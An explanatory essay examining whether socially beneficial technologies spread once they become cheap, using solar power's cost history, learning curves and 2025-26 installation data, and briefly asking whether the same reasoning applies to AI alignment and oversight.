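# Do socially beneficial technologies spread because they are cheap, and does the answer apply to AI?

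## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Some technologies do much of their good for people who never bought them. A solar farm that replaces a coal plant gives the towns downwind cleaner air and slows global warming, but its owner can't charge people for these benefits. Left alone, markets tend to supply too little of such technologies. The textbook remedy is for governments to tax the harmful technology, subsidise the beneficial one or pass a law.

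Another answer, made popular largely by the falling price of solar power, is that if a beneficial technology is cheap, people will buy it for selfish reasons, even in countries whose governments have no interest in the problem. Supporters of this view argue that political will then matters much less. In his 2025 speech *A Moment of Opportunity*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres declared that no government, industry or special interest could stop the move to clean energy, and gave market economics as the first of three reasons. Yet he also warned that "it won't happen on its own" and asked for action in six areas of policy, including a price on carbon.

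### Price and performance parity

*Beyond Force* (2023), by Robin Gaster, Robert Atkinson and Ed Rightor of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the claim more forcefully. It proposes one test for climate policy, "price/performance parity" or P3. A green technology reaches parity when it costs the same as the dirty one for the same performance, without a subsidy for the green technology or a tax on the dirty one. An electric car passes when its lifetime cost matches that of an equivalent petrol car and its range, refuelling and reliability are about as good. The comparison applies where the customer receives the service, so the cost of solar power must include the grid and supplying electricity after sunset. Once a technology reaches parity, *Beyond Force* says, market forces and people's general willingness to help "will do almost all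 the work."

Their case rests mostly on poor countries and on politics. Countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, emit close to two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide, and their governments will put growth first. They won't pay extra for clean energy, and rich countries won't pay it for them. Voters in rich countries also resist paying more. The French government dropped a fuel tax rise of about 5 percent after the yellow vest protests that began in 2018. In ITIF's *Mend It, Don't End It* (2025), Gaster adds that clean energy gives its users nothing new except lower emissions, so it can compete only on price. That seems too strong. Guterres's other two reasons were that sun and wind free a country from imported fuel, and that solar panels can reach villages where nobody will build a coal plant. Some buyers will pay for those benefits.

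ITIF still supports some public spending. Gaster and his colleagues draw four cost curves. Curve A is the fossil technology that the others must match on cost. Technologies on curve B are on course to do so as production grows, and ITIF accepts subsidies for adoption to speed this up. Those on curve C level off at too high a cost however much is produced, so they need research that shifts the whole curve, such as work on a battery chemistry other than lithium-ion. Technologies on curve D have no conceivable route to parity. Gaster's 2025 paper suggests tripling the US Department of Energy's research budget, on the ground that inventors capture only a small part of the benefit from their inventions. So ITIF's claim is partly about timing, with governments helping a technology to reach parity and markets taking over after that.

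ITIF can explain away almost any counterexample to the parity test, because it counts availability, quality, terms of sale, reliability "and much more" as performance. When India auctions the rights to 121 new coal mines while also building a lot of solar, ITIF can reply that Indian solar is not yet at parity when delivered to the customer. That may be true, but if parity means matching the rival in every respect a buyer cares about, it is close to true by definition that people adopt what reaches parity, and we learn little about whether a low price is enough.

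Cost competitiveness is a narrower idea and easier to test. A technology is cost competitive if it costs the buyer no more than its rival for the same service, and anyone using the term should say whether that is with or without subsidy. Unbranded ibuprofen is cost competitive with branded ibuprofen without subsidy, since the same dose of the same drug sells for less, but many people still buy the brand.

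*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay from the company AE Studio, suggests that alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend) could become the competitive choice, much as solar power did. Jacob Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* applies similar reasoning to the testing and oversight of AI systems. Steinhardt expects market forces and liability to spread both once they are cheap.

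### Four links

Put together, the claim is a chain with four links:

1. Engineers and manufacturers can make the beneficial technology cheap.
2. Its being cheap makes people adopt it.
3. Its adoption displaces the harmful rival, meaning that people use less of the harmful technology as a result.
4. AI resembles the cases in which the other three links hold.

Any of these four conditions can hold while another fails. For example, cheap electric scooters could spread through a city without replacing any cars if their riders used to walk. The claim needs all four conditions, so someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 41 percent chance.

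The links may also depend on government help. Solar panels may be cheap because governments paid for the early factories, and drivers may buy electric cars because a law is about to ban petrol cars. The claim that political will matters less is true only if the links hold mostly because of price, at least after some point. Evidence that a technology became cheap and then spread doesn't show this by itself.

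### What the price leaves out

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the price. Suppose an electricity company needs one more megawatt-hour (MWh), roughly a month's use for an American home. The company can get it for $50 from a coal plant it already owns, or for $65 from a new solar farm. Both prices are realistic. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), the investment bank's annual comparison, gives $34 to $69 per MWh for running existing American coal plants and $40 to $98 for new solar farms without subsidy. Generating the coal power also releases about a ton of carbon dioxide. Suppose each ton does $30 of damage to people who neither buy nor sell the electricity, leaving aside the smaller harms from making solar panels.

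| Source of one MWh | Company pays | Harm to others | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing coal plant | $50 | $30 | $80 |
| New solar farm | $65 | $0 | $65 |
| New solar farm, after a fall in price | $45 | $0 | $45 |

At first, coal is $15 cheaper than solar for the company but $15 more expensive for society, so the company burns coal. Then the price of solar falls to $45 and the company switches. It switches only because solar is now cheaper for it, not because of the $30 in pollution damage, so the switch doesn't show that the market has dealt with the pollution. If the damage had been $300 or zero, the company would have switched at the same solar price. If coal later drops to $40, the company will switch back, even though the damage from coal hasn't changed.

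*A Convenient Untruth*, an essay on climate policy, makes the same point about real coal plants. When a cheaper solar plant replaces a coal plant, the coal plant happened to cost more to run even without counting its emissions. Low prices are still very useful on this view, since they can lead to the result that a buyer who cared about emissions would have chosen. But nothing guarantees that the clean option will be cheaper everywhere. The essay's doubtful cases include cement, long-haul flights and Alaskan homes in winter.

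Official American estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon have ranged from $5 in the first Trump administration to over $200 under Biden, Lazard notes, and the current administration maintains no estimate. In the example, the break-even point is $15 a ton, so the $5 estimate would make coal the better choice for society as well at the original solar price.

That doesn't include the harm from soot and sulphur. Clean Air Task Force (2026), a campaigning nonprofit, attributes more than 6,600 premature deaths and $100 billion of damage a year to American coal plants, using emissions from 2024. George Mason University's *New paper in Science quantifies mortality risk from power-plant pollution* (2023) describes a study that estimated 1,600 deaths in 2020, down from an average of more than 43,000 a year between 1999 and 2007. The two estimates cover different years and probably use different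 methods, but a fourfold gap suggests that such estimates are imprecise. Electricity bills don't account for these deaths, which are numerous even by the lower estimate.

### Substitutes and add-ons

Solar power can beat coal on price because both generate electricity. Solar is a substitute technology, meaning it performs the same service as a harmful technology and can replace it. An LED bulb is a household example, since it lights a room and replaces the old bulb.

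An add-on technology reduces the harm from something people keep using, but makes it more expensive. A catalytic converter, for example, cleans a car's exhaust. The driver makes the same journeys in a more expensive car, and the cleaner air mostly benefits other people. A smokestack scrubber, which removes sulphur from a coal plant's fumes, likewise raises the plant's costs mostly for the benefit of others.

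The distinction matters because an add-on competes with doing nothing, which is free. *A Convenient Untruth* makes this point about removing carbon dioxide from the air: "It's hard to be cheaper than free." Even if the price of a scrubber fell by 90 percent, it would still be an expense. It can't become cost competitive unless it also gives the buyer something worth having, such as a by-product to sell, and the essay expresses doubt that anyone could find a market for billions of tons of captured carbon. Strictly, then, the claim about cheapness covers only substitutes. Making an add-on cheaper has the weaker benefit of making it easier for a government to require it or pay for it. Whether the comparison with clean energy holds therefore depends largely on whether AI safety work is more like the LED bulb or the catalytic converter.

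### Measuring cheapness and the response to it

A solar farm costs a great deal to build and nothing to fuel. A coal plant needs fuel every day. To compare them, analysts use the levelised cost, the average lifetime cost of a unit of electricity from a plant, with future costs and future output both discounted:

levelised cost = Σ [Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ Σ [Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

Here Cₜ is what the owner spends in year t, Eₜ is the electricity the plant produces that year, and r is the discount rate, which reflects the return investors want. The same calculation works for a coffee machine. A $200 machine that makes 300 cups a year for five years, with 20 cents of beans in each cup, has a levelised cost of 33 cents a cup if r is zero. At 7 percent it is 36 cents, because the owner pays for the machine up front but gets the coffee over five years.

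Solar power needs no fuel, so most of its cost is upfront spending on equipment, and interest rates matter a lot. In Lazard's figures, the average cost of new American solar rises from $53 to $83 per MWh when the cost of capital goes from 4.2 to 10 percent, even though the panels are the same. Any claim that solar is cheaper than coal therefore assumes a particular cost of capital.

Levelised cost also doesn't account for when the electricity is generated. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, calls direct comparisons of technologies by levelised cost misleading for this sort of reason. A megawatt-hour at noon, when every other solar panel in the region is also producing, is usually worth less to the grid than one on a winter evening. The agency therefore compares each plant's cost with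 the estimated revenue it could earn. In its projection for 2031, onshore wind and solar have similar average levelised costs, yet developers add much more wind and hardly any solar. The investors in the model act only on economic value, so this result is evidence against assuming that the technology with the lowest levelised cost will spread most.

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price, as the percentage change in the quantity they buy when the price rises by one percent. If a café raises its prices by 10 percent and sells 20 percent fewer cups of coffee, the elasticity is −2, probably because customers can go to another café next door. If the price of petrol rises by 10 percent and drivers buy only 3 percent less, the elasticity is −0.3, because they still have to get to work. Cheapness spreads a technology quickly only where the response is strong. But a strong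 response can also keep the new technology from displacing the old one. If cheap clean power leads people to use far more electricity, some of the new supply meets the extra demand and the coal plants keep running.

Buyers don't all respond at once. The market share of a successful technology, plotted against time, usually traces a stretched S, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening. ITIF describes the spread of mobile phones in roughly this way. After years of experiment, designs became standard and prices fell, then sales rose quickly and eventually even old people bought them. In the simplest model, the logistic curve, the share F grows each year in proportion to F × (1 − F). Growth is slow at first because there are few users for others to learn from, and slow again later because few people are left to persuade. At a rate of 0.4 a year, going from 1 to 10 percent of the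 market takes six years and going from 10 to 90 percent takes eleven.

Whoever fits an adoption curve has to choose the market share at which it flattens, and the early years look much the same whether that ceiling is 30 percent or 100. The curve can therefore make a technology with 5 percent of the market look certain to take the rest when it may not. The curve also shows shares rather than amounts, so if a market doubles while the clean technology goes from nothing to half of it, the dirty technology still sells as much as before.

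## How did solar power become cheap?

Solar panels became cheap partly because people bought a lot of them while they were still expensive. Lower prices bring in more buyers, and more buyers let manufacturers build bigger factories, pay for research and fix their mistakes, which lowers prices again. So cheapness and adoption, the first two links in the chain, helped cause each other. Who paid for the expensive panels changed several times.

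### Who paid for the expensive panels

The best-known history is *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* by Greg Nemet, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*), Nemet sums up the history by saying that America created the technology, Germany built a market and China made it cheap. Japan kept the industry going between the American and German stages.

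Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It wanted to power telephone equipment in remote places, and satellite builders soon wanted solar power too. Both paid far more for electricity than households did, but neither had access to a power line, so solar was arguably already the best value for them. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the US government also began to fund solar, as part of a programme aimed at energy independence. Solar got less than 1 percent of the programme's budget, and most of the rest went to nuclear power and synthetic fuels.

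The government spent some of its money on solar panels. Under the "Block Buy" programme, officials bought them from manufacturers in rounds, each with stricter price and efficiency terms. The cost of a panel fell fivefold between 1974 and 1981, according to the research-policy news service Science|Business. The Reagan administration then cut the solar budget by 90 percent, and the purchases ended in 1985.

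Japanese electronics companies such as Sharp and Sanyo put tiny solar cells in calculators, watches and toys to make these products stand out. Nobody would pay much extra for a solar calculator, so the companies had to learn to make cells very cheaply. In the mid-1990s the Japanese government offered households a 50 percent rebate on rooftop panels, which it reduced to zero over ten years. About 200,000 households signed up and paid the rest themselves. Nemet thinks they wanted some mixture of electricity, independence and less pollution.

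Germany spent much more. A law passed in 2000 set a feed-in tariff, which guaranteed owners of new solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. The guaranteed price was lower for each year's new owners, which encouraged people to install panels early. The guarantee also removed most of the risk, so owners could borrow at about 2 percent. The German market quadrupled in the first year. Households paid for the tariff through their electricity bills, but heavy industry was exempt. Nemet considers the exemption unfair to poorer households but probably necessary to stop industry from blocking the law. The interviewer puts the total cost at over $200 billion in today's money. The Green Party, which had entered government in 1998, wanted cleaner air and a way out of nuclear power, which many Germans feared after the Chernobyl accident.

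Critics thought the German subsidy was a waste. In *Subsidies and Costs in the Solar Industry*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that even after a cut the subsidy was up to five times the wholesale cost of electricity in the US, and mocked talk of "imminent cost competitiveness". Germans did pay a great deal for their solar power, but the doubts about its future turned out to be mistaken.

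Chinese entrepreneurs built factories to supply the Germans. According to Nemet, the Chinese government took little interest. One group, with experience from a solar laboratory in Australia, raised $5 million for a small factory in Wuxi and persuaded sceptical Germans at a trade show to buy its panels. Chinese solar companies later raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the New York Stock Exchange and spent it on machines from Switzerland, Italy and the US. So subsidised buyers in Europe paid for the panels, and foreign investors paid for many of the factories. China introduced its own feed-in tariff only in 2011. By about 2018, Nemet says, developers were signing contracts to sell unsubsidised solar power for less than fossil power.

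### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, noticed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law:

C(x) = C₀ (x / x₀)⁻ᵇ

Here x is cumulative production (the total made so far), C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and b measures how steeply cost falls as production grows. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a $100 gadget costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

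For solar, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), put the fall in levelised cost between 2010 and 2025 at 89 percent. Assume that world capacity doubled six times over those years, a 64-fold rise, which is about right. Then:

- The cost in 2025 was 0.11 of the cost in 2010, so (2⁻ᵇ)⁶ = 0.11.
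- The sixth root of 0.11 is 0.69, so each doubling cut the cost by about 31 percent.
- That makes b about 0.53.

IRENA estimates that the cost of building a solar farm falls by 34 percent each time cumulative capacity doubles. Its model also includes the effect of cost on adoption, with a 1 percent fall in cost raising yearly installations by about 1.34 percent (a price elasticity of -1.34). Together, these effects mean that 1 percent more cumulative capacity lowers cost by about 0.6 percent, which raises yearly installations by about 0.8 percent. For capacity to keep growing at the same percentage rate, yearly installations would have to rise by 1 percent. On these figures, the feedback greatly amplifies an outside push, such as a subsidy or a growing economy, but growth would gradually slow without one.

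Learning rates for single regions are less reliable. IRENA's range from 15 percent in Brazil to 49 percent in Europe, although both import most of their panels from China. Europe's rate is probably higher because it had already installed a lot of solar by 2010, not because it learned three times as fast. Its capacity has doubled fewer times since then, so the formula assigns each doubling a larger share of a price fall that mostly happened in Chinese factories.

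### Learning or the passage of time

A cost curve can't show by itself that production caused the fall. Suppose that a technology gets cheaper by a fixed percentage every year however much anyone makes, because science advances and other industries invent useful things. This is a general form of Moore's law, the rule of thumb about computer chips. Now suppose that cumulative production also grows at a steady rate g, so that x = x₀eᵍᵗ. Putting that into Wright's law gives:

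C = C₀ e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ

If cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling, cost falls by 10.6 percent a year. The same data would fit equally well if cost fell by 10.6 percent a year regardless of production. Buying panels early makes them cheaper sooner if production drives the fall, but if time drives it, governments should wait and buy at the lower price.

Uneven growth in production would help to distinguish Wright's law from a fixed yearly fall in price, but as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out, cumulative production usually grows quite smoothly. Solar is a partial exception. Science|Business reports that capacity grew about 100-fold in the two decades from 1981 and module prices fell by 79 percent, while in the next two decades capacity grew about 600-fold and prices fell by 96 percent. Prices therefore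 fell by 7.5 percent a year in the first period and 15 percent a year in the second, which doesn't fit a fixed yearly fall. Wright's law fits somewhat better, though the learning rate (the fall in price with each doubling of capacity) still rises from 21 to 29 percent.

Even this doesn't settle which caused which, since prices might have fallen faster for some other reason and attracted more buyers. War production offers a cleaner test, because armies ordered more tanks and aircraft to win the war, not because prices had fallen. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports that François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that, for military goods in the Second World War, growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If solar is similar, subsidies for buyers did help lower prices, but a simple learning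 curve overstates their effect.

### What made the panels cheaper

Engineers can also look inside the panel. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote an equation for what a panel costs per watt:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels that work)

A solar panel cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. Between 1980 and 2012, panel efficiency, the share of sunlight a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8 to 15 percent. Silicon wafers became about a third as thick, and the size of a typical factory grew from 1 to 1,000 megawatts of panels a year.

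It is hard to divide the fall in cost among the improvements because their effects multiply. If a manufacturer halves the silicon in each panel and doubles the panel's output, silicon cost per watt falls by 75 percent, though either change alone would have cut it by 50 percent. Kavlak and colleagues split such joint savings in proportion to the logarithm of each change, which in this example attributes half to each. They found that better efficiency was the largest single contributor, accounting for 23 percent of the total fall.

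They then sorted these items by the kind of activity behind them. Public and private research accounted for 59 percent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning on the factory floor for 7 percent. Some of the sorting required judgement. For example, they split savings on glass, frames and other materials equally between research and scale. Research remained important when they tried other splits.

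The percentages are shares of the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall happened before 2001, so they mostly describe the years before the German boom. Bigger factories accounted for 36 percent of the fall between 2001 and 2012, up from 8 percent in the earlier period. A $1 saving that hardly mattered to a power company in 1980 could decide whether it bought solar in 2010.

Kavlak and colleagues credit policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, with about 60 percent of the fall in solar costs. That figure includes the effects of economies of scale, factory learning and half of the research. It assumes that companies did half of the research, and did it because policy had given them customers. If company research achieved nothing, which they think unlikely, policy's share drops to about a third. Both figures seem a little high, since they attribute all of the market's growth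 to policy, including sales for calculators. At most 23 percent of the fall came from other industries, mainly computer chips.

In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) modeled what solar manufacturers would have done without subsidies. The model covers 15 large manufacturers competing between 2010 and 2015, each deciding whether to pay to make its panels more efficient. Gerarden estimated the cost of such an improvement, about $109 million, from how often the companies chose to make one. When he removed the subsidies but held production costs at their actual level, buyers installed 51 percent less solar. When manufacturers could also respond to the smaller market by innovating less, installations were 78 percent lower than with subsidies, and prices fell only about a third as much as they actually did.

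The second result depends on a large assumption. Efficiency accounted for only 3 to 32 percent of the fall in production costs in these years, and Gerarden assumes that subsidies reduced all other costs in the same proportion, which he calls "somewhat speculative". If subsidies affected efficiency alone, counting innovation raises their estimated benefits by only 4 percent, instead of more than doubling them. There is therefore strong evidence that subsidies increased panel sales, but weaker evidence on how much cheaper they made panels.

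Gerarden also estimates that when German subsidies encouraged innovation, 86 percent of the extra solar power that resulted was installed outside Germany. German households paid for a benefit that mostly went to people in other countries, which helps explain why few governments did the same.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Solar would probably have become cheap eventually without deliberate policy, but it would have taken much longer. Satellites, remote telephone equipment and calculators provided some demand, and the chip industry provided silicon and know-how. If module prices had kept falling after 2001 at 7.5 percent a year, as they had over the previous two decades, they would have reached their 2021 level in about 2042. Even that date may be too early, because policy was already supporting solar in those two decades, through the Japanese rebates and the last of the American purchases.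 The chip industry also had government help, as Nemet told Science|Business that it lived largely off American defence contracts in the 1960s.

Nemet counts about 35 years in which solar power made little progress: 1958 to 1973, 1981 to 1996 and roughly five years after the 2008 financial crisis. He thinks the world could have saved about half of that time. The modern panel more or less existed by 1985, but it lacked customers. In 1983 Wolfgang Palz, who ran the European Commission's solar research, asked for 400 to 750 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) to build factories, and at least 500 million more to subsidise buyers. The Commission instead kept spending tens of millions a year. Germany later spent far more than Palz had requested, so his plan would probably have started the fall in price but not completed it.

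Around 1910, the inventor George Cove showed a solar panel on a New York rooftop. His company collapsed after he was allegedly kidnapped and told to give up his solar patent. In *Lost potential*, Srivastav (2023) supposes that the company survived and applies a learning rate of 20 percent to a hypothetical production history. Solar then becomes cheaper than coal in 2002 or 2007, depending on how much Cove produced at first, instead of in 2016. Assuming faster growth in the 1940s moves the date to 1997.

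Srivastav presents this as a thought experiment and claims no causality. Its main weakness is that it assumes enough people would have bought the panels. Production grows by 50 percent a year from 1960 to 1980, a more than 3,000-fold increase, when solar power still cost far more than coal power. The actual history suggests that few people would have paid for them. Nemet's version is easier to believe because it only needs governments to continue programmes they had already begun.

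### Why nuclear power stayed expensive

Nuclear power started earlier than solar and received far more public money, and scientists understood the physics of both. But reactors stayed expensive, and nuclear power stalled after reaching about a tenth of the world's electricity. Wind turbines and batteries, by contrast, followed learning curves like solar's. Science|Business describes such technologies as modular, meaning that they consist of many small units that factories make to a settled design.

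Manufacturers get a lot of practice when units are small. Doubling cumulative production ten times, starting from the first unit, takes 1,024 units. For a 400-watt panel, that is about 0.4 megawatts, enough to cover the roof of a large shop. For a one-gigawatt reactor, it is about 1,000 gigawatts, more than all the reactors in the world. A panel maker can also try a new idea cheaply and drop it if it fails. Nemet contrasts a 40-cent solar cell for a watch with a $5 billion nuclear plant, which must be built whole or not at all. Makers of small products can also sell to small markets before they reach large ones. Solar engineers could move freely between Australia, Germany and China, while governments restrict nuclear knowledge because of its military uses.

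Other technologies tied to a particular site have also become more expensive. IRENA found that the levelised cost of new hydropower rose by 41 percent between 2010 and 2025, and that of geothermal power by 53 percent. Developers probably used many of the best sites first. Part of a solar farm's cost also depends on its location, through permits, labour and grid connections, which helps to explain why building one costs more than twice as much in the US as in China.

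### How the forecasts have fared

In 2010 Doyne Farmer, one of the economists who studied war production, predicted that solar would be cheaper than coal within about a decade. He says people thought this "whacky", but he was right. If anything, learning curves underestimated how far the price would fall. Applying the usual 20 percent learning rate to six doublings after 2010 gives a fall of 74 percent, which would have left solar more than twice as expensive as it turned out to be.

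In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Farmer, Rupert Way and others used such curves to argue that a fast switch to clean energy would save the world trillions of dollars. Srivastav, a colleague at Oxford, writes that the method has outperformed most rival methods. Panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. That fits the forecast of cheaper solar but isn't good evidence of learning, because IRENA attributes the fall mainly to Chinese companies building too many factories and selling at very thin margins.

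In 2025, developers added roughly a quarter to the world's solar capacity. At a 20 percent learning rate, that growth should have cut costs by about 7 percent. The cost of building a solar farm did fall by about 6 percent, but the levelised cost didn't fall, mostly because borrowing became more expensive.

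## Once clean power was cheapest, did it spread without help?

China, the United States and Pakistan all cut their support for solar power between mid-2025 and early 2026. By then solar was cheaper than new fossil power in most of the world. If ITIF is right that markets drive almost all adoption once clean power costs no more than fossil power, installations should have kept growing.

### The evidence up to 2025

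In July 2026 IRENA estimated that more than 90 percent of the large-scale renewable capacity added in 2025 was cheaper than the cheapest new fossil alternative. Average levelised costs were $44 per MWh for solar, $33 for onshore wind and $78 for offshore wind, according to its announcement on the news site Zawya. New gas power became more expensive over the same period. A turbine shortage roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant in the US, and gas power cost nearly $100 per MWh in Italy, Germany and Japan. Dardour and colleagues report that developers added more than 690 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024.

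The 90 percent figure makes renewables look slightly cheaper than they are. It covers only projects that developers chose to build, and they mostly avoid places where solar or wind would be expensive. It also compares renewables with new fossil plants, not with old coal plants, which can be cheaper to keep running. But it shows that most of the 2025 boom came from plants that were cheap by the usual measure.

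Pakistan is probably the best example of buyers adopting solar on their own. The Pakistan Solar Association, an industry group, describes the boom in a chapter of SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026). Between 2021 and 2024, the price of grid electricity rose by 155 percent as the government removed subsidies under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, while the price of Chinese panels fell fivefold. A household could recover the cost of its panels in two to four years. Pakistan imported 17 GW of panels in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2023. The official plan had projected 12.8 GW of solar by 2030. There are no official figures for most of what has been installed, but one independent estimate put the total at 34 GW in 2025, and another put it at 51 GW by March 2026.

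The government did offer some help through net metering, a rule that let households offset the electricity they bought with the surplus they sent to the grid. But only 6.8 GW of the roughly 30 GW that the association counted in June 2025 was net-metered, so most owners bought panels without that benefit.

Pakistan's government also accidentally helped solar by making grid electricity so expensive. The retail price includes the cost of the wires and of payments to fossil plants for being available, whether or not they run. Those payments exceeded 2.1 trillion rupees (about €6.5 billion) in 2024. To save a household money, rooftop solar only had to cost less than the retail price, which is much easier than costing less than a coal plant's generation.

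### What each country changed

SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's trade body, counts 664 GW of new solar in 2025 and forecast in June that additions would fall 8 percent to 612 GW in 2026. In November the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, forecast in *Renewables 2026* that additions of all renewables would fall 11 percent to 733 GW, ending a run of 21 record years, according to EFE's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026).

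The analytics firm GlobalData calls this the first fall in solar installations since 2018, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). But BloombergNEF found no earlier fall in records going back to 2000, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*. Counts of solar capacity differ partly because some measure the direct current that panels can produce, while others measure the alternating current that converters can pass to the grid. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) identifies this as a source of significant uncertainty in global totals. A solar farm's panels can usually produce more than its converters can pass on, which probably explains most of the gap between SolarPower Europe's figure of 664 GW for 2025 and IRENA's of just over 500 GW.

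The change that mattered most was in China, where the owner of a new solar farm received a guaranteed price until 1 June 2025. Owners of newer farms must sell on the power market or win a contract for difference, which sets a "strike price". The owner receives the difference when the market price is below the strike price, and usually pays it when the market price is above. Patel (2026), in *Chart: Why China's solar boom is slowing down*, writes that the contracts cover only some projects, at prices far below the old guarantee.

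China installed 93 GW of solar in May 2025, the last month of the old system, and 14 GW in June. In the first nine months of 2026, it installed 55 percent less than in the same period of 2025. The IEA cut its forecast for China's renewable growth by 116 GW, or 13 percent, mainly because projects had become less profitable (Kizhakedath 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*).

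In the United States, a law passed in July 2025 ended a 30 percent tax credit for homeowners at the end of that year and made credits for solar companies expire sooner. The Interior Department also made permits on federal land harder to get. Solar installations fell by 14 percent in 2025, to 43 GW. This is weaker evidence than China's fall, because most of the credits were still available. Developers blamed several gigawatts of delays on uncertainty about the rules, though the deadlines may have encouraged some of them to build sooner. SolarPower Europe expects installations across the Americas to grow by 11 percent in 2026.

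Pakistan replaced net metering with "net billing" for new solar owners on 10 February 2026. They now receive 8 to 11 rupees for each unit they export, while a unit from the grid costs them up to 50. Suppose a household uses 40 of every 100 units its panels produce and exports the rest:

- If each exported unit used to cancel one that the household bought, 100 units were worth 5,000 rupees.
- With exports at 10 rupees, they are worth 40 × 50 + 60 × 10 = 2,600 rupees.
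- Panels that used to pay for themselves in four years now take nearly eight.

The Pakistan Solar Association thinks the new rule could reduce new rooftop installations by 30 to 40 percent through 2027. Households can avoid some of what they would lose under the rule by storing power for the evening. The value of Pakistan's lithium-ion battery imports had already doubled in 2025.

### Rival explanations

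Developers hurried to finish projects before the guarantee ended, which explains some of China's fall. China installed 277 GW of solar in 2024 and 315 GW in 2025. If demand had stayed at its 2024 level and developers had only moved 38 GW of projects forward from 2026 to 2025, they would still install about 239 GW in 2026. That is near the top of the Chinese industry association's forecast of 180 to 240 GW. David Fishman, an energy consultant whom Patel interviewed, suggested about 120 GW.

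The nine-month figures make 239 GW look unattainable. Even if China had installed its whole 2025 total by that September, a 55 percent fall would mean 142 GW in the first nine months of 2026, and developers would have to add almost 100 GW in the last three. The IEA also expects China's renewable installations in 2031 to be 13 percent below their 2025 level, and a rush in 2025 wouldn't explain a gap that lasts so long.

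Francesco La Camera, who runs IRENA, said in an interview in Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* that the main cause of the slowdown was that countries can generate more electricity than they can transmit. In the first half of 2026, enough clean power to supply Mexico for a year went unused in China. Brazil supports his view most clearly. About a quarter of its solar electricity failed to reach consumers in 2025, nearly double the share in 2024, and developers completed half as many gigawatts of large solar farms as they had the year before.

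But grids become crowded gradually, and China's installations collapsed just after the price guarantee ended. The two explanations also overlap, because ending a price guarantee exposes developers to the low market prices that come with a crowded grid.

Saturation may explain more in Europe. Household solar installations in the EU fell from 17.7 GW in 2023 to 9.6 GW in 2025. SolarPower Europe thinks that many of the keenest buyers already own panels and that the remaining ones care more about price. Several governments had also reduced their support, and electricity prices had fallen since 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to saturation. Worldwide, solar supplies only 9 percent of electricity, which leaves plenty of room to grow.

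Solar also became a bit more expensive. Panel prices are 10 to 30 percent higher than in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). If panels make up a quarter of the cost of a solar farm, that adds 2.5 to 7.5 percent to the total. Developers would then install 3 to 10 percent less, based on IRENA's estimate of how strongly installations respond to cost. Higher panel prices probably don't explain the whole global fall, even though this estimated drop could be as large, because they affect buyers in every country and SolarPower Europe expects installations outside China to rise by about 40 GW.

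The change in Chinese policy therefore looks like the main cause. Even so, 2026 should be the second-best year on record for renewables. In 2023, governments promised to triple the world's 2022 renewable capacity by 2030. The IEA expects capacity to reach 2.6 times the 2022 level by then, and now expects it to triple in 2032.

### The fuel-price shock

The Iran war began at the end of February 2026 and made oil and gas much more expensive, which increased demand for solar. In April, China's exports of solar cells were 60 percent higher than a year earlier. AP found a solar company in Bangkok that was fully booked until March. An installer in the Philippines who used to get four or five enquiries a week now gets that many a day.

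This is good evidence that buyers respond to price, since the alternative suddenly cost more and solar hadn't improved. Some of the figures need care, though. The Philippines imported about three times as many Chinese solar products in the first quarter of 2026 as a year before, but the war had begun only a month before that quarter ended.

Both households and governments responded. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, says energy security has replaced environmental concern as the main reason renewables are growing, according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026). In Europe the effect has been much smaller than after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because this shock came after the winter. Without the war, the global fall in 2026 would probably have been larger.

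### How a cheap plant can lose money

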